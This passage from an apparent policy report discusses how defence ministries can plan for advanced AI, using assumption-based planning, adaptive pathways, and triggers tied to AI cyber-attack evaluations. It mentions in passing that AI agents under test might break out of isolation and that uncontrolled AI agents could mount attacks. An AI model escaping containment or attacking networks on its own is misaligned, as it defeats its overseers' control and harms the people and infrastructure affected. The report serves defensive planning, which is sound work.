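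In October, Trump created a Super Intelligence Force, chaired by director of national intelligence Jay Clayton, to recommend how far the federal government should regulate AI. RedState, a conservative news site, reports in *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) that the group has 120 days. Its deadline is therefore around the beginning of February 2027, about when the steering committee's report is due. The Force has asked the President's science advisers to study risks to cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, risks in biology, and the control of AI models and who is accountable for them.

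Those subjects overlap with Mitre's five problems more than any other new executive body's agenda does. The Force can therefore consider capabilities that do not exist yet, but its task is to advise on the government's role in regulating AI. Someone else would have to turn its findings into military plans and budgets.

Clayton said that the first meeting had set out "a protocol and path" for carrying out the accord. It is unclear whether the accord will make companies report incidents, as the new channel between Washington and Beijing would require. A duty to report would work only if companies monitored their agents closely enough to know what the agents had done. OpenAI was slow to trace the Hugging Face attack, which suggests that companies may not be monitoring them that closely.

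### Britain, NATO and France

Britain has put much of its expertise on advanced AI outside the Ministry of Defence. AISI, which tested Mythos Preview and Astra, belongs to the government's science and technology department. It measures existing models, but its estimates of how quickly their skills are growing also help officials plan ahead. Developers give it access voluntarily, so they could withhold the models that matter most. The Government Office for Science looks further ahead with scenarios for 2030, well beyond the two-year limit in the national risk assessment. Neither body decides what British forces buy.

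Britain's *Strategic Defence Review* of June 2025 mostly concerns AI and drones that forces can use soon, for example in a "digital targeting web" to link sensors with weapons by 2027. It also recommended that the ministry spend at least 10 per cent of its equipment budget on novel technologies each year. Planners would not need to commit that money to a particular submarine or aircraft long in advance. This would give them some flexibility without having to forecast AI's capabilities, but only if they don't tie up the money in new long contracts. The ministry can also spend it on cheap drones, so the percentage does not show how much Britain is preparing for advanced AI.

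NATO owns few forces and influences its members mainly through common standards and capability targets for each country. Its AI strategy, revised in July 2024, focuses on responsible use and faster adoption. In 2025 NATO bought a version of Palantir's Maven system, about six months after defining what it needed. NATO's scientists also publish studies of how technology may develop over the next 20 years, including uncertain capabilities. The detailed targets for each country are secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether these studies have changed them.

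France has tried both approaches. In 2024 its armed forces ministry created an agency, AMIAD, to develop AI for the military and bring it into service. In 2019 the ministry had begun a project called Red Team, which hired science-fiction writers to imagine threats to France between 2030 and 2060. The writers worked with scientists and military experts, and did not have to show that a threat was probable. This is a cheap way to find dangers that a forecast would miss. However, a vivid story can distort priorities, as the American list of mostly terrorist scenarios did, and the ministry still has to decide which of the imagined threats to spend money on.

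### What is known about China

China's public statements about military AI are mainly about using it. The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, has said for years that warfare is becoming "intelligentised", meaning that AI will be used in everything from drones to command decisions. In April 2024 the PLA replaced its Strategic Support Force with separate forces for information networks, cyber operations and space. The reorganisation could help the PLA adopt AI, but it does not show what Chinese planners expect AI to become.

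There is some public evidence of civilian preparation for AI emergencies. In April 2025, Xi Jinping told senior Communist Party leaders that China needed systems to monitor AI, give early warning of its risks and respond to emergencies. Such systems could help in many kinds of AI crisis, whether or not AGI arrives, but the speech does not show that they work or that the armed forces have a part in them.

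China does not publish enough about its defence planning to show whether any military body has a job like the steering committee's. Banks asks in the letter which Chinese scientists and officials shape views on the future of AI, and how they see the opportunities and risks of AGI. Intelligence agencies may know more than the public, but they can misjudge a secret programme, as the Allies did when they overestimated Germany's atomic bomb project. American planners could overestimate or underestimate a Chinese AGI project.

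## How a defence ministry can build a plan that adapts

The Pentagon's steering committee is due to report on advanced AI by the end of January 2027, and new models could make its forecasts obsolete within months. Officials can prepare by listing the developments that would make their plans wrong, watching for them and deciding beforehand how to respond. Two planning methods help them do this systematically. One grew out of work for the US Army, and engineers use the other to protect cities from floods.

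### Assumption-based planning

RAND researchers developed assumption-based planning while helping the US Army plan up to 30 years ahead. The Army had been extending present trends into a most likely future, and the Soviet collapse showed how badly that can fail. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes how planners can start from an existing plan and look for whatever could break it.

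Planners begin by listing their assumptions, the statements about the future on which the plan depends. An assumption is important if its failure would require significant changes to the plan. Organisations rarely write down all their assumptions, so planners also have to interview people and study how the organisation works. They then ask which important assumptions could fail within the planning period. They mark an assumption as vulnerable if at least one plausible event would make it false, and they don't have to estimate that event's probability.

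For each vulnerable assumption, planners choose a signpost, an observable event or threshold that shows the assumption is weakening. They also look for shaping actions, which help keep the assumption true, and hedging actions, which prepare the organisation in case the assumption fails. Dewar's 2002 book *Assumption-Based Planning* gives the example of someone who plans to drive to a restaurant in an unreliable car. Having the car repaired is a shaping action, and asking to borrow a neighbour's is a hedging action. To find hedging actions, planners imagine that the assumption has already failed and plan again for that world.

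In 1987, analysts using an early form of the method found that the writers of a proposed military doctrine had assumed the United States would keep its lead in advanced long-range weapons. The writers revised the doctrine to address the need to maintain that lead. The lead later grew more secure, so the case shows that the method can uncover a hidden assumption, but not that it prevented a failure. Dewar and his co-authors concede that nobody can prove a planning method works without running a competing plan alongside it. They instead judge the method by whether planners find it useful, which is a weak test because planners may also like a method that only makes them feel prepared.

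### Adaptive pathways

A ministry also has to decide the order of its actions, because some take years and some rule out others. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) combines ideas from Dewar's work with a method for sequencing actions. Planners estimate a sell-by date for each action, the point at which it will no longer meet the objective. The date depends on how quickly conditions change, and a rough range such as 40 to 60 years is enough. Planners then work out which actions could replace it and draw the possible sequences like a metro map, with stations showing where they can switch from one action to another.

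In one invented map, officials can choose among four actions. Two would meet the objective for a century in every scenario, one would do so in all but one scenario, and one would fail after about five years. Officials might still sensibly pick the five-year action if it is cheap and they can switch later without losing much. *Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways (DAPP)* (Haasnoot, Warren and Kwakkel, 2019) describes the finished strategy as a set of initial actions, long-term options, and signals for when to take up an option or reconsider.

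London's flood plan, Thames Estuary 2100, is an established example of a plan that adapts. The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, expects the Thames Barrier to protect the city until about 2070. The planners prepared options ranging from higher river walls to a new barrier downstream, rather than committing to one forecast of sea level. They monitor ten indicators, including sea level and how often the barrier closes. In the winter of 2013–14, operators closed it 50 times, far more than in any earlier winter. One stormy winter does not establish a trend, so the planners review the indicators at set intervals instead of reacting to each reading.

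They intend to choose the barrier's successor by 2040, because it could take 30 years to design and build. Flood works often take that long. After the disastrous flood of 1953, the Dutch took about half a century to complete their dams and barriers, according to ClimateChangePost. A trigger therefore has to come early enough for the replacement to be built before the existing action's sell-by date.

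This is much harder with AI. The sea rises by a few millimetres a year, and tide gauges have recorded it for over a century, whereas an AI model can have a skill that its predecessor lacked a few months earlier. A ministry can partly make up for this by splitting a slow action in two. If replacing a network takes five years, of which design and tendering take two, the ministry can pay for the design now and order the equipment only when a trigger is reached. The replacement then takes three years from the trigger instead of five, and if the threat never appears, the ministry has spent money only on the design.

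### Long network attacks without a state

Suppose a ministry relies on ordinary commercial security at the ports and haulage firms that move its equipment, because its officials believe that only a state could mount a long autonomous network attack and that fear of retaliation restrains states. The assumption that only a state could do this is important, because if it is false the ministry needs a different way to protect its supplies. It is also vulnerable, because a criminal group could download an open-weight model able to carry out such an attack.

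A ministry can use AISI's 32-step test network as the signpost. Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model, first completed the attack in April 2026. Open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months, so the ministry could have expected an open-weight model to complete it between August and November.

It happened slightly earlier. On 23 July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, had completed the attack in one of ten attempts. CAISI is the US government's counterpart to AISI. Moonshot then released the model's trained parameters, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

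Kimi K3 was still weaker than Mythos Preview, reaching step 17 on average compared with Mythos Preview's 22 in April. In 41 tests on flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, it never managed to run arbitrary code, while the best American models did so in 20 on average. The testers had also given it a way into the network, which had no defenders and was deliberately built with a route through it. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended systems on its own. The ministry's assumption has therefore failed for such networks, which may include those of some haulage firms, but could still hold for the ministry's best-protected networks.

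The near match with the predicted window does not show that the lag is reliable. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had warned that its estimate did not predict whether open models would repeat April's large jump. Later measurements differ. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places GLM-5.3, the leading open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index, six to seven months behind. But The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей* reports that, in tests on simulated networks by the company Vals, an open DeepSeek model completed 73 per cent of tasks at $2 to $3 per attack, while OpenAI's restricted cyber model completed 81 per cent.

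The number of successes that triggers a response matters because ten attempts is a small sample. A model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time has a 40 per cent chance of at least one success in ten attempts, but only about a 1 per cent chance of three or more. Requiring three successes therefore avoids most false alarms, but 38 per cent of tests would miss a model that succeeds 30 per cent of the time. One success is a reasonable trigger for cheap, reversible steps, while a ministry might want three, or a success on a harder network, before doing anything expensive. Kimi K3 would have met the first of these standards but not the others.

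An illustrative table for this assumption and one about self-improvement might look like this:

| Assumption | Signpost | Trigger | Owner | Pre-authorised action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only states can mount a long autonomous network attack | Results of each major open-weight model on the 32-step network | One complete attack in ten attempts | Head of the ministry's cyber command | Within 30 days, disconnect exposed supply systems that nobody can patch or monitor, warn contractors and call up specialists under existing contracts |
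| AI is not speeding up its own development enough to upset the plan | Outside estimates of research speed at leading AI companies, every three months | Twice the earlier pace at two companies, or at one company in two successive estimates | Chief scientific adviser | Within 90 days, review all long contracts, begin quarterly plan reviews and release reserved money for testing and security |

METR's finding that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled would count as one of the two estimates needed in the second row. Its margin of error is wide, so the ministry may act on a false alarm. That risk is acceptable when reviewing contracts but much less acceptable when cancelling a submarine.

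Dewar and colleagues advise planners to choose signposts that are unambiguous and hard to fake. The network test meets both criteria well, since any government can download an open-weight model and repeat the test. Research speed is a poorer signpost because the evidence comes from the companies, which may want to look fast to investors or slow to regulators. Planners also cannot use it to track a secret foreign programme.

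The ministry should also look for shaping actions. For example, a government could require data centre companies to check who rents machines large enough to run Kimi K3. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, so even at half a byte each it needs about 1.4 terabytes of fast memory, and most criminals would have to rent machines that large. The checks would delay some attackers until smaller models gained the same skill or foreign companies offered machines without checks.

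A ministry could gain time by starting to prepare when a closed model first shows a capability. AISI treats the lag before open models catch up as preparation time. If the cyber command had begun finding and listing exposed systems when the closed model succeeded in April, it would have had about three months before Kimi K3's release. Segmenting a large network might take 18 months, longer than any such lag, so the ministry should begin that work without waiting for a trigger.

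### Measures, costs and drawbacks

Few people who propose preparations for advanced AI publish budgets. Most of the figures below are rough calculations for a hypothetical medium-sized ministry, meant to show which measures cost millions and which cost billions.

**Testing frontier models.** A ministry's own staff can have new models attack copies of its networks, or search its sonar recordings for submarines, before an enemy does something similar. 100 attempts on AISI's Zero Energy network would cost about $43,000, at the higher of the two median costs that Help Net Security gives. A team of 50 people on $250,000 each would cost far more, at $12.5 million a year.

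Generous and colleagues want to run the much larger search for threats in an "AI Factory for Defense Science". They do not estimate its cost, though they mention that companies were considering $4 billion computer clusters in 2025. They also guess that adversaries will soon use AI to generate and evaluate tens of thousands of military technology breakthroughs each week, but they offer no evidence for that number. A testing team could start small and ask for more computing power if it finds real weaknesses. The main drawback is that the team's results would be valuable to an enemy and its agents might break out of the tests, so the team needs isolated machines and strict security.

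**Hardened and segmented systems.** Better protection and separation for 100,000 computers would cost $200 million at $2,000 each, excluding any work on software inside weapons. It would also slow legitimate data sharing. It is not a complete defence, since two models got through Zero Energy despite its separate sections. The ministry should count on segmentation to slow an intruder, and pay for staff who can use that time to respond.

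**Fallback communications.** High-frequency radio can cross an ocean without satellites, and couriers can carry printed orders if every network is down. Two thousand radios at $20,000 each would cost $40 million, plus the cost of regular training. These methods are slow, a radio signal can reveal the sender's position, and people soon forget procedures they do not practise.

**Legal authority and named leads.** Naming a lead for each type of crisis takes little effort, yet Mengesha and colleagues found that even in Britain, no body is responsible for working out what AI crises would require across departments. Each lead also needs legal powers, such as the power to make a cloud company cut off a customer. This power works best on computers inside the country, so a country with few data centres may gain more from agreements with its allies. Officials could also misuse the power or shut down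 the wrong machines. Because a crisis may change type, the leads need a rule for handing over command, for example if an apparent terrorist attack turns out to be the work of uncontrolled AI agents.

**Standing arrangements with laboratories and allies.** A ministry can agree with AI companies on early access to models, security clearances for some of their staff and a phone line that is staffed at night. Generous and colleagues say that the US government can use the most powerful models for only a few of its most important defence needs, mainly because it lacks computing infrastructure and buys too slowly. Liaison with companies takes perhaps a few dozen staff, but officials who depend on a company's goodwill may hesitate to criticise its products. A ministry can also exchange crisis scenarios with allies. Mengesha and colleagues expect that keeping intelligence out of these scenarios would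 avoid most classification problems.

A ministry can make its acquisitions easier to change by writing contracts with dates at which it may stop or switch suppliers, and by buying equipment with spare power, spare space and published specifications for connecting new parts. If these features add $5 million to a $100 million system and reduce the cost of a later change from $40 million to $10 million, they are worth buying when the chance of needing that change is above one in six. However, this flexibility can encourage officials to keep changing their requirements, which is a common cause of delays and overruns.

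**Varied deterrent forces.** A country with several kinds of nuclear forces is less likely to lose all of them to one AI discovery. Adding another kind costs tens of billions of dollars, judging by the $76.6 billion that the US Navy committed to 14 submarines in July 2026. Giving existing submarines different software and patrol patterns is much cheaper but does not protect against a flaw in their shared design. Entirely new means of attack could also start an arms race.

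Few writers have commented on every measure, so the entries below are partly inferred from their wider arguments. The proposals in the last two rows are the most contested.

| Measure | Rough cost | Prepare before probabilities are known | Treat AI as a contest between states | Field existing AI and build resilience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing frontier models | Over $10 million a year; billions for large-scale computing | Support | Support | Support testing, doubt the largest computers |
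| Hardened and segmented systems | Hundreds of millions | Support | Support | Support |
| Fallback communications | Tens of millions | Support | Support | Support |
| Legal authority and named leads | Mostly staff time | Support | Support | Support leads, wary of emergency powers |
| Arrangements with laboratories and allies | Mostly staff time | Support | Support | Support |
| Changeable acquisition | A few per cent of each contract | Support | Support | Support |
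| Varied deterrent forces | Tens of billions | Divided | Support | Support only cheap changes |
| Offensive programmes to find new weapons | Secret, possibly billions | Divided | Mostly support | Oppose as a priority |
| Large state AI project | Tens of billions or more | Divided | Divided | Oppose |

Offensive programmes and defensive testing overlap, because a team that finds a way to detect its own country's submarines has also found a way to detect a rival's. A ministry that wants only the defensive benefit can limit the team to testing the ministry's own equipment and choose not to build what the team discovers. Rivals may not believe that the ministry is holding back, and some people who see AI as a contest between states would consider the restraint foolish.

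A large state AI project would make a government less dependent on companies, which appeals to some people who fear loss of control and some who want to win. Those who want to win disagree about it, because Hendrycks and his co-authors think it would provoke sabotage. The case for the project also depends on the disputed claim that the first country to develop AGI would gain a lasting advantage. Most of the other measures do not, so a ministry can start them before that dispute is settled.

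### When nobody acts on a trigger

American defence officials already work with a trigger under the Nunn–McCurdy Act. If a weapons programme's unit cost rises far enough above its baseline, the programme must end unless the Secretary of Defense certifies, among other things, that it is essential to national security. The Sentinel nuclear missile passed the limit in January 2024, and officials later put its cost at about $141 billion, 81 per cent above the earlier estimate. In July the Pentagon certified the programme and ordered it to restructure. That may have been the right decision, since the missiles Sentinel replaces are very old. But it suggests that officials will override a trigger if the action attached to it is drastic and they have no acceptable alternative.

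A more modest action is easier to carry out. The owner of a trigger should be able to order the action without asking anyone, and it should start by default. A minister could have 14 days to stop it in writing, with a copy to the parliamentary defence committee. The minister would then be accountable for inaction as well as for a false alarm.

People can also avoid acting on a trigger by disputing it. Mengesha and colleagues point to climate negotiations, where disagreement about where a dangerous threshold lies, or whether the world has crossed it, can block joint action. Competition is another reason to back out of a commitment. Mengesha and colleagues note that Anthropic's revised safety policy makes any slowdown conditional on verifiable measures by its rivals. A ministry that plans to limit its own use of AI agents after an accident would face similar pressure if an enemy kept using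 them. The ministry can reduce disputes by naming the test, the number of attempts and the testers in advance, but it cannot remove the pressure from competition.

Money may not be available when the trigger is reached. A US military service that first asked for funds after Kimi K3's test in July 2026 would normally have waited more than two years for them. A reserve of, say, $50 million for the actions in the table would avoid the delay. Legislatures are reluctant to approve money without knowing how the ministry will spend it, and a fixed list of triggers and actions could partly reassure them. The ministry can also sign contracts now for work it may order later, and pay suppliers a small fee to keep people available.

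A list of a ministry's important, vulnerable assumptions would be very useful to an enemy, but if officials classify all of it, port operators and haulage firms will not know what to do. Mengesha and colleagues argue that their register of crisis capabilities reveals only gaps that an adversary could infer anyway. That is plausible for general functions such as shutting down rented computers, but not for a particular radar that nobody can patch. A ministry could publish its triggers and the actions it expects of companies, and keep the weaknesses secret. If a rival government controls a signpost, the ministry may also have to hide the trigger, because the rival could otherwise stop just short of it.

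Private companies own much of what a ministry needs to observe and control. In *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), players in the robot exercise expected to rely on the owners of affected networks for information about what the AI was doing. A company can also change or withdraw a model during a crisis. As a precaution, a ministry can keep an open-weight model on its own computers. AISI notes that the provider can't alter or discontinue such a model, and that running one is usually cheaper. But the strongest open-weight models tested for hacking ability in mid-2026 were Chinese and months behind the best closed ones, so a ministry would have to check them for hidden flaws and accept weaker results.

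Triggers also go out of date. Mengesha and colleagues say that the US planning scenarios of the mid-2000s shaped official lists of capabilities long after the threats had changed. By December 2026, tests of closed models had moved from the 32-step network to a much harder one, and open-weight models may soon complete the older test so often that one more success means little. Each trigger needs an expiry date, perhaps a year after it is adopted, by which its owner must renew it or propose a harder one.
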